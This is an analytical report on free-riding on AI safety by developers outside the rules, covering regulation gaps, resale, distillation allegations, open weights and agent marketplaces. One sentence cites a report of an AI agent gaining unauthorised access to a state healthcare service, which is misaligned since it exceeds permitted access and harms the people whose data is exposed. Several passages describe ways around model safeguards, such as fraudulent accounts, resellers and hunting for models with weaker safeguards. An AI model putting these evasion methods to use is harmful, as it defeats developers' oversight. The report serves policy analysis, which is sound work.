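# Free-riding on AI safety by developers outside the rules

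## What does free-riding on AI safety mean?

Free-riding on AI safety means benefiting from other developers' safety work, such as through lower risk, public trust or open infrastructure, without sharing the cost. The problem arises because safety rules bind some developers but not others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare, that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law. They also noted that companies frequently deploy AI systems outside the jurisdiction where they developed them. A firm that must test its systems can therefore compete for the same customers as a firm that does not have to.

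Two invented firms, R and U, sell similar AI products to the same customers. R sells a general-purpose AI model and a range of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools, services or other agents. The law requires R to test every model and agent before selling it. U sells from a permissive jurisdiction, which is a country or state whose law requires little of AI developers on the matter in question, or whose authorities rarely enforce that law. R is a regulated developer because the testing rule applies to it and somebody can enforce it. Since that rule does not bind U in practice, U is an unregulated developer.

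U still has market access, the practical ability to reach R's customers. It may sell to them directly, through a reseller or inside another firm's product, or it may release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. R's compliance cost is everything it gives up to meet the rule, including the testers' wages, audits, extra computation, the business it turns away and the weeks of delay before each launch.

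### Public goods, externalities and the free-rider problem

A public good is something that people can't practically be kept from using, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Street lighting is the usual example, and low risk from AI is another. If R's testing makes an AI system less likely to help someone break into a hospital's records, every patient benefits, even those who have never heard of R, and so do U's managers.

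An externality is a harm or benefit that a deal causes for someone who isn't part of it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that lets people make intimate images of others without their consent. The harm to the victims doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Firms have the least reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace. An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, described the result as "privatized profits but socialized harms", and added that recklessness at any one AI developer threatens the employees of all the others.

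R's testing creates a positive externality, which makes free-riding possible. The entry *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions that make free-riding likely: each member of a group benefits mainly from what the others contribute, a member gives up more by contributing than it gets back from its own contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do.

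U's situation clearly meets the conditions about benefit and cost. It less clearly meets the remaining condition, because only a few firms build the most capable models and they watch one another closely. If U takes enough of R's customers, R may test less, leaving U with less safety work to benefit from. The philosopher David Hume observed in 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot. The small number of leading developers is therefore some reason to hope they can cooperate, but this applies less to the far more numerous firms that build and run agents on top of their models.

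If nobody pays for safety, there is a free-rider problem but no free-riding, because there is no safety work to benefit from. U can free-ride only while R, or someone like R, keeps paying for safety.

The public good in AI safety is the reduction in danger to everybody else, which an AI company cannot charge for. Writers on AI have not always been careful to distinguish this from AI itself. In May 2023 the philosopher Tim Jushvik argued that a company which voluntarily paused its research would give its rivals a free ride. That argument holds up, but he also compared AI itself to a subway that everyone wants and nobody wants to fund. The comparison is loose, because an AI company can charge for its model and cut off anyone who does not pay.

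### Three complaints that R might make

R's managers might complain that U benefits from the lower risk and public trust that R pays for, that U reuses R's published safety research and tools, or that U undercuts R on price or speed because it avoids the cost of safety work. People call all three free-riding, and an example with invented numbers helps to distinguish them.

Suppose that testing costs a firm 10, and that each firm that tests makes the market safer and more trusted, which is worth 6 to R and 6 to U. If both test, each receives 12, pays 10 and comes out 2 ahead. If only R tests, R loses 4 and U gains 6. U's free ride is the 6 it receives from R's testing, not the whole gap of 10 between them. That gap is the cost of testing, which only R pays, and it would still be 10 if R's testing had no shared benefit.

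So U is free-riding in the strict sense when it benefits from R's risk reduction and the trust R earns. When U undercuts R, that is unequal competition. U would have the same kind of advantage if it had found cheaper electricity.

Unequal competition can still greatly damage safety. Bengio and colleagues describe a trade-off between speed and safety: a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Governments may face the same choice if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures. Bengio and colleagues describe this pressure but do not measure it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of firms racing under a common danger, likewise separates the harm that each racer imposes on others from the contest for the prize. The distinction matters for policy because U would still want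 to launch first even if it had to pay for all the damage it causes, and guaranteeing R its customers would still give U no reason to pay for safety that others enjoy.

Competition does not always reduce safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several firms that build competing products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it is not fully paid for the benefits its safety work creates further down the supply chain.

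U's reuse of R's research fits the definition of free-riding, because a published paper or test suite is a public good that U uses without having paid for it. The label is awkward, though, since R chose to publish and everyone should want U to use the result. Reuse can even turn U from a free-rider into a contributor. Suppose U gains 6 from its own testing, and R's free tools cut the cost of that testing from 10 to 4. U now has a selfish reason to test.

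Any harm comes earlier, when R decides whether to fund research that will also benefit its competitors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects this spillover to hold back exploratory safety research more than small improvements to established methods, because exploratory work has large upfront costs and results that others can easily copy. Trout infers the shortfall from the general economics of research; the supporting evidence is a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said that safety research should have higher priority.

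### Risks that add up and risks that depend on the weakest link

How much U's free ride matters depends on how the efforts of separate firms combine. Economists had usually assumed that the total supply of a public good was the sum of what everyone provided. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) added a weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution sets the level for all, and a best-shot rule, under which only the largest one counts.

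Ordinary AI-assisted fraud is roughly a risk that adds up across developers. Criminals use AI systems to write scam messages, and each developer that makes this harder removes some scams from the total. If R blocks this use and U does not, people still receive fewer scams than if neither did.

Help with biological weapons is closer to a weakest-link risk, whose size depends on the least careful actor rather than the average one. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. A novice needs only one capable model without those safeguards, so if U sells one, the novice can use it and avoid R's precautions. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) likewise points out that even if OpenAI dealt with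 every risk from its own systems, others could still deploy dangerous capabilities.

Invented numbers can illustrate how the incentives change. Testing still costs each firm 10. If the firms' risks add up, one firm's testing is worth 6 to each of them. If safety depends on the weakest link, testing is worth nothing until both firms do it, and then it is worth 12 to each.

| Who tests | Risk that adds up | Weakest-link risk |
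|---|---|---|
| Both | R +2, U +2 | R +2, U +2 |
| Only R | R −4, U +6 | R −10, U 0 |
| Neither | R 0, U 0 | R 0, U 0 |

With a weakest-link risk, U cannot free-ride, because R's testing alone produces no benefit. U has a reason to test too, since doing so raises its payoff from 0 to 2. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted from theory that free-riding would be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. Their laboratory experiments strongly confirmed this.

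That is less reassuring for R than it seems. U joins in only because it gains the full 12. If its gain fell to 5, as might happen if most of the victims lived abroad and could never sue, U would stay out, and R would have spent 10 without reducing the danger. When the risks from R and U add together, R gets some benefit from its spending whatever U does.

*One bad apple spoils the barrel* reports experiments in which groups had to reach a threshold of contributions, and in some treatments nobody knew exactly where the threshold lay. This uncertainty was particularly harmful under the weakest-link rule, where nobody could make up for one player's low contribution, but it did not affect contributions when they were simply added together. AI developers face similar uncertainty, since nobody can yet say how much testing is enough. In the experiments, non-binding pledges helped groups reach the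 threshold, especially under the weakest-link rule.

Real risks rarely fit either column exactly. A fraudster whom R turns away may switch to U. This is an example of leakage, which occurs when a rule causes activity to move from regulated to unregulated suppliers. Enough leakage could leave the public worse off than having no rule. Conversely, a weapons risk depends on the weakest link only once U's model is good enough to help an attacker. Until then, R's safeguards delay the danger.

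### Why one careless developer matters to the rest

Public trust in an industry usually depends on the combined precautions of all its firms, but after a disaster it depends on the least careful one. Trout argues that customers can judge the reputation of a firm or a whole industry more easily than the quality of a particular product. A firm that takes fewer precautions therefore profits from its competitors' higher standards, but a single catastrophe at that firm can ruin the reputation of all of them.

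Trout's main precedent is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. It brought a public and regulatory backlash against the whole American industry, whose members came to see themselves as "hostages of each other". When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and embarrassing facts began to come out, other plant owners pressed the two sides to settle. The industry also set up a body to inspect its members' plants, and its mutual insurer covers only firms that belong to that body. Nuclear accidents also fed successful anti-nuclear movements abroad, in countries such as Germany and Switzerland. This should worry R, because an accident caused by U could do R political damage even if it happened far away.

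The argument has limits, some of which Trout acknowledges. Users can see when a chatbot is unreliable, so a firm that fixes frequent, visible faults gains customers. Free-riding on reputation is most serious for rare, severe events, and no AI accident on that scale had happened when Trout wrote, so the case rests on analogy. Trout, who recommends making some insurance compulsory, also works for a company that sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research. American nuclear operators policed one another with the backing of a federal regulator that could revoke licences, but R has no such backing against U.

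U can also be dangerous without being selfish. Trout imagines an idealistic founder who sincerely believes that a new system is safe, ignores the few outsiders able to judge, and releases it. The more such people act alone, the more likely one of them is to make a catastrophic mistake.

Certification would help buyers tell the two firms apart and let R keep more of the trust it pays for. A certificate is a checkable statement by a third party that an agent, model or developer meets a stated standard. Without certification, R faces adverse selection, in which good sellers leave a market because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones and will not pay them more. The same problem can arise in an agent-to-agent market, where AI agents find, hire and pay other agents with little human involvement. Private gatekeepers, such as cloud providers, app stores and payment networks, could also refuse to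 serve U.

### Unregulated by which rule?

A firm is "unregulated" if a particular rule doesn't cover it, whatever the firm's nationality or conduct. U may well choose to test carefully.

The most obvious way for a developer to fall outside a rule is to be located where it doesn't apply. A firm engages in regulatory arbitrage when it chooses its location or business structure so that a weaker rule applies. Developers can also fall outside rules that apply only above a certain amount of training computation, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by spending more computation when it answers questions instead. Even a firm that a rule plainly covers can escape it if enforcement is weak. A rule may also not have taken effect yet. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations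 for high-risk systems by 16 months, while the act's transparency rules took effect on August 2.

Western commentators often treat Chinese developers as U. In 2023 Jushvik warned that if the United States regulated AI research, China and Japan could free-ride. But China already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and that summer it added the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). These require security assessments and algorithm filings from services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. They cover training data, discrimination and privacy, but also require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", so part of what a Chinese developer spends on compliance goes to political control rather than the kind of safety that concerns R. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr,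 2026) also describes a national safety framework from September 2026 that addresses AI agents and the loss of human control over advanced systems.

It is unclear how firmly the authorities apply all this. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a Georgetown University research centre's translation of a Chinese national standard, includes a note that the stricter parts may be unenforceable because competition among Chinese developers is so fierce.

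To people in other countries, an American firm can look like U. Brookings describes the US federal approach in mid-2026 as voluntary. However, KEDM (2026), a public radio station, reported that the government had begun to vet the most advanced models for cybersecurity risks and that many states had passed their own laws. A US developer may therefore count as regulated under a state law at home, but as unregulated under an EU duty that no authority can enforce against it. Carr accuses the United States of exporting the risks of AI while keeping the rewards, and cites an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to Australia's state healthcare service.

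China's Measures have a similar gap. The Chinese authorities can take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, but Article 2 exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer in Hangzhou that sells only abroad therefore doesn't need a security assessment under the Measures. Whether it needs one elsewhere depends on the law where its customers live.

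## How do developers outside the rules reach customers and shared infrastructure?

U can reach R's customers by several routes. Different companies control each one, and different safety duties fall away along it.

### Direct sale

In a direct sale, U runs the model on computers that it owns or rents. Customers reach it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. An app store, a payment company or U's cloud provider could refuse to deal with U, and a government could order internet providers to block it. U does not have to do the testing that R's law requires before launch. It can still look for misuse, filter the model's answers and ban customers, because every request goes through its computers, but nobody in R's country can make it do so.

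Customers also have to trust U's description of what they are buying. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, alleges that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi models. The report says the forwarded material included working login details from several large Chinese companies. If so, these customers could not have learned about the model answering them by checking Kimi's safety record.

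### Download

If U releases an open-weight model, people usually download it from a repository (a website that stores models). The repository could refuse to host the model, but that does little good once people have copies, because they can pass them on and U cannot recall them.

Fewer duties apply here than in a direct sale. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that monitoring, user bans and classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) all depend on controlling access to the model. Once the weights are public, nobody can apply these measures to every copy. U can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but someone with the weights can undo this with further training.

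### Hosting by a regulated cloud provider

A cloud company in R's country can download U's model and rent out access to it. Because the company controls that access, it could decline to offer the model or turn away a particular customer. It can also restore the monitoring, filters and bans that a download removes, and customers' data doesn't have to reach U.

The host can test the finished model, but it did not choose the training data and may not know what went into it. Rules written for developers may also not require the host to test. If the host does the safety work, though, this is still a safer way for most customers to use U's model than running a bare copy.

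### A product built on U's model

A regulated company can also build U's model into a product and sell it under its own name. The American company Anysphere did this with Cursor, its programming assistant. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a model for writing code, without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A user spotted the Kimi name in a technical identifier, and Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, confirmed the connection. He said the base accounted for about a quarter of the computation behind the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

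Each company had different duties:

- Moonshot, as developer of the base model, owed whatever testing and documentation the law required of it, so far as anyone could enforce that law against a Chinese firm.
- Fireworks owed Cursor the service it had contracted to provide. It could have refused to host Kimi.
- Anysphere answered to Cursor's customers for privacy, security and honest description of the product. It could have chosen another base model.

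Anysphere may have taken on some of a developer's duties too. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model normally counts as the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. By Robinson's figures, Cursor used about three times as much as went into the original. Anysphere's duties in the EU would then cover the changes it made, while Moonshot would remain responsible for the base model.

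Moonshot's licence separately required very large commercial products to display the Kimi K2.5 name, but that was a duty to Moonshot, which did not complain. Cursor's customers learned from a user whose model they were using. If something went wrong, they could at least hold an American company responsible, which they could not have done if they had downloaded Kimi themselves.

### Resale of access

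A reseller obtains access to another developer's model and sells that access, often to customers the developer will not serve. The reseller may be outside the rules even if the model is R's and has been fully tested and filtered. R could close the reseller's accounts, and cloud platforms and card companies could refuse to serve the reseller.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security, but resellers supply these customers anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic's filters still screen every request sent through resellers, but Anthropic no longer knows who the customer is, and a customer whose account is banned can switch to another.

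Resale makes it much harder for developers to vet their users, which matters most when the same answer could serve a good or a bad purpose. In its September report, Anthropic describes a reseller's account that carried requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had Claude draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim of the research was to weaken a virus. Anthropic concluded from this and similar cases that developers can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users they have vetted.

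Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has connected both downloads and resale to real attacks. In November 2026, its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's explanation that attackers were combining widely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Security professionals originally used such frameworks to test their own organisations' defences. Attackers who use them work faster and more cheaply, and search more thoroughly.

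The NCSC also wrote that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their activity was easy to detect for now, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The NCSC's explanation groups open models with illegal resellers, so readers cannot tell how much either contributed. Criminals also use regulated developers' models without a reseller. For example, Anthropic found that one group stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

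### Distillation

Resellers sometimes save their customers' conversations and sell them to buyers who want them for distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about firms that distil a competitor's model without permission.

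The student can gain the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. R's monitoring, filters and user bans operate outside the model, so the student doesn't acquire them from the model's answers. R has also trained the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but the student learns to do this only if the saved answers include enough refusals. A distiller who asks mostly about programming will collect few refusals. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes a White House warning that distillers can also deliberately remove protections.

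General reasoning, by contrast, seems to transfer widely. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help people reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested answers hardly touch on those subjects. In February Anthropic said safeguards were "unlikely" to survive distillation, and by September it said they do not transfer. The later claim is too strong as a general rule, because a distiller could add its own safeguards, though nothing in the process requires it to.

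R charges for its model's answers and tries to keep distillers out, so distillation is not free-riding in the strict sense. But R's safeguards can delay someone who wants help building a weapon only until U's model is good enough to provide it, and distillation can shorten that delay.

### What the American side alleged in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. In its September report, Anthropic named more firms and gave much larger numbers.

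| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
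| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |

Between those two reports, Anthropic wrote to US senators about Alibaba. In the letter, Anthropic counted nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The September figure for Alibaba is about five times as large and covers a partly different period, so either the campaign grew quickly or Anthropic later found more of it.

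The traffic figures are weak evidence of how much the student models learned. Some of the traffic was also unrelated to dangerous abilities. Anthropic alleged in February that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics. If so, DeepSeek was using an American model to help it comply with China's rules on political content.

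Anthropic's account of Zhipu is more troubling for R. Zhipu allegedly tried to extract cyber capabilities from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A distiller can therefore look for the regulated developer with the weakest safeguards.

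OpenAI, the American developer of the GPT models, made similar accusations. In February it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. Yusuf Mahmood testified to the same committee that Google and xAI had made such accusations too.

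The US government took up the complaint in April, when a memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of working through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the day before the memo, a House committee advanced a bill to list the firms responsible and allow sanctions against them.

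On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on six Chinese AI firms, which The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* identifies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They called this practice, known as distillation, "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these firms build models, and argued that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained this way. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

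### How the accused firms and China answered

The Next Web reports that none of the six firms responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* about the June accusation when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". In September, Anthropic alleged that SenseTime had bought transcripts of conversations with Claude.

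Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, and threatened to retaliate against any American restrictions. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. Chen and Li add that the advisory provided no evidence.

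Outside observers cannot check most of the American evidence. Anthropic attributed the traffic to particular firms using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies, and it has a commercial interest in stopping cheaper competitors. The ministry's general defence of distillation does not answer the charge of fake accounts, since Anthropic also accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique. Large-scale distillation is likely, because the accusations are detailed and several American companies agree, but how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from it is far less certain.

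### Should developers release model weights?

Several of the accused firms release their models' weights, so the argument about distillation soon became one about open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American models, alarmed Silicon Valley in July. Amid reports that US officials might restrict Chinese models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other organisations signed a letter defending open weights. The trade publication PPC Land counted 77 signatories.

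OpenAI's signature on the letter was a little surprising, because two days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or foreign armies, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asked for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

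Amodei accepted the letter's points that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

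The law firm Mishcon de Reya partly defends open release in its review of Anthropic's proposals. It argues that professionals need open models to analyse sensitive data, do regulated work and carry out authorised security tests. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere. The firm finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and would not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. It recommends regulating according to capability and risk, which is close to what Amodei wants.

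The practical disagreement is therefore over what should happen before a very capable model's weights become public. A release can't be undone, which is a strong reason to test first. Martin reports that one of the NCSC's chief technology officers expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, which gives Amodei some support on cybersecurity. But almost everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open ones. A testing rule also would not reach U unless its government took part. Amodei acknowledges this and thinks China might cooperate, at least on biological weapons.

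### Who pays for the shared infrastructure?

Besides customers, U needs computers, software and knowledge, much of which other people provide.

| Shared resource | Who pays for it | What U gives in return |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Cloud companies, which recover the cost from customers | The rental price |
| Model repositories | The companies that run them, their investors and their business customers | Often nothing beyond the models it uploads |
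| Open-source software | Volunteers, foundations and firms whose staff write it | Nothing, unless its engineers share improvements |
| Open protocols, the common rules that let programs communicate | The firms and foundations that write and maintain them | Nothing, unless it helps with that work |
| Published safety research | Developers, universities and governments | Nothing, unless it publishes its own |
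| Incident reports | Firms that disclose their failures, and the bodies that collect the reports | Nothing, unless it reports its own failures |

U does not free-ride on a cloud provider it pays. It may free-ride on open-source software, but R loses nothing when U copies it. The same is true of published safety research, such as work by Anthropic and the research company AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer.

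Incident reports are a harder case because honest reporting can hurt the developer. A developer that describes its failures helps competitors learn from them and gives customers a reason to leave. In its September report, Anthropic admitted that its biological filter had largely failed to impede research on toxins. U can read that admission, fix the same weakness in its own system and say nothing about its own failures. Public bodies record some of the incidents that developers don't report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, where the entry *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026) records the September advisory. But a public monitor can record little about failures that a developer keeps secret and nobody else notices.

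U can free-ride on R's safety work while also contributing to shared resources, by releasing a useful free model that other companies in R's country build their businesses on. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American startups urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, arguing that doing so would make American companies less competitive.

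## What happens when certified and uncertified AI agents compete in the same market?

An AI agent that can't do part of a task can hire another agent that can, which gives U one more way to reach R's customers. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes a financial report by using one helper to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures from the filings, and a third to analyse them. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, expect businesses to use many cheap specialists like these because the most advanced models cost too much for most tasks.

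Suppose R and U each sell an agent that extracts figures from company filings. An independent tester has certified R's agent, while U's is uncertified. A bank's agent needs this work done and will choose which agent to use without asking anyone at the bank.

### One purchase, step by step

The bank's agent first has to find possible helpers, and two open protocols make this easier. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI systems to outside tools and data. A program that offers tools through MCP sends the agent a list describing each tool and the inputs it needs. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 so that agents could work with one another. Under A2A, each seller publishes an "agent card", a small file that gives the agent's name, provider, skills and web address. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 30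 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twenty supported MCP, but only six supported A2A, all of them platforms for businesses.

The bank's agent then has to pick a helper, and most of what it can read about the candidates comes from the sellers. U can describe its agent as thoroughly tested as easily as R can. A provider can sign its A2A card, but the signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since, not that the description is true. The MCP specification advises developers not to trust a tool's description unless they trust the server that sent it.

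Speed may matter more than the description. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market where agents for customers and businesses register, search, negotiate and pay through a central platform. The AI models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If R's agent runs safety checks before it answers, U's offer may arrive first.

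Next, the bank's agent delegates the task by sending the helper the filings and instructions over A2A. The helper reports whether it is working, waiting for information or finished, and returns the result as a file. Google designed A2A so that agents could cooperate without revealing how they work internally. This protects trade secrets, but it also prevents the bank from seeing whether the helper skipped a check, kept a copy of a confidential document or hired another helper.

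Finally, the bank's agent pays. Several companies launched payment systems for agents in 2025.

| Payment system | How a payment works | What it confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol (Google) | The customer signs a digital record of what the agent may buy | The customer authorised the purchase |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | The buyer's agent hands over a payment token that works only for one seller and up to a set amount | The payment is valid and within the limit |
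| x402 (Coinbase) | The seller's server replies with a price, and the buyer's agent pays in a digital currency | The money arrived |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) and Agent Pay (Mastercard) | The card network vouches for the buyer's agent | The network recognises the buyer's agent |

These systems mainly protect shops from rogue shopping agents and customers from purchases they did not approve. The bank, however, is worried about whether the agent it is hiring is safe. In their 2025 versions, none of these protocols or payment systems required a seller's agent to pass a safety test. A card payment gives the bank some information about who runs the agent and where, because payment companies normally check a business before opening an account for it. But a seller can take payment through x402 without opening an account.

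Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that conventional bank checks are too slow and expensive for agents that make many tiny payments. They prefer open blockchain networks, partly because they don't want a few technology companies to control and tax all trade between agents. But U can join an open network too. To address this, they propose attaching machine-readable receipts to payments, which could show what an agent ran and who approved it.

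At the end of 2025, few agents identified themselves reliably. Staufer and colleagues found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests so that a website could verify where they came from. Of the 30 products, seven had published technical identifiers and internet addresses that a website could check, and six were designed to look like an ordinary person using the Chrome browser.

### Why the safer agent may lose sales

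Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks take extra computation and time, so safer agents may lose out to agents that don't run them. They call this adverse selection and cite the economist George Akerlof, who described the problem in the used-car market in 1970.

Higher costs alone don't cause adverse selection, though, because buyers will pay more for a safer agent if they can recognise it and its safety is worth the extra money to them. An illustration with invented numbers shows what happens when either condition fails.

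R's certified agent costs 10 a task, including the safety checks and the certificate, and fails 1% of the time. U's uncertified agent costs 8 a task and fails 5% of the time. Each failure does damage of 100, so the average damage per task is 1 for R's agent and 5 for U's. With that damage included, the total cost per task is 11 for R's agent and 13 for U's, so the certified agent is better overall.

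Suppose first that the bank bears all the damage but can't tell the agents apart. R's agent prevents 4 in damage, so the bank would pay up to 4 more for it if it could identify it, but it won't pay extra for a claim that any seller can make. U and the other uncertified sellers can profit at any price above 8, so competition pushes the price below 10 and the certified agents leave the market. The bank ends up with U's agent and a total cost of 13. R can't signal quality by charging more, because U could charge the same and keep the difference.

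A certificate would solve this if buyers believed it. R could then charge anything from 10 to 12 and still be the better choice, even if U cut its price to 8. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar safety certificates, which would let an agent command a higher price. They also point out that it isn't always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance, which would make it hard to say how much a certificate is worth. Their paper gives the argument for adverse selection but doesn't measure whether safer agents are losing business.

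The uncertified agent is sometimes the better choice. If a failure did damage of 20, R's certified agent would cost 10.2 in total and U's uncertified agent would cost 9. The total costs are equal when a failure does damage of 50. In many jobs a failure would do less damage than that, and requiring a certificate for all of them would waste money.

Buyers can also check some kinds of work themselves. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools that write short code, whose output a person can judge in seconds. The bank could compare a few extracted figures with the original filing, but it would have much more trouble checking two days of an agent's work across a dozen systems.

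AI buyers might make the problem worse. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, note that adverse selection destroys a market precisely when buyers reason correctly about it. A human buyer who trusts a seller's promise may keep a good seller in business, but an AI agent that recognizes that any seller can make the same promise, and so refuses to pay extra for it, could drive that seller out sooner.

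### When someone else bears the damage

Even if certificates work perfectly and the bank knows which agents are certified, it bears only part of the damage when its agent makes a mistake. The rest falls on outsiders, such as investors who rely on the wrong figures.

| Share of damage the bank bears | Cost to the bank of R's agent | Cost to the bank of U's agent | Cheaper for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
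| One-fifth | 10.2 | 9 | U's |
| Half | 10.5 | 10.5 | Neither |
| All | 11 | 13 | R's |

A bank that bears a fifth of the damage saves 1.2 per task by choosing U's agent, but the average damage to outsiders rises from 0.8 to 4. A clearer label wouldn't change the bank's choice, because it already knows that U's agent fails more often.

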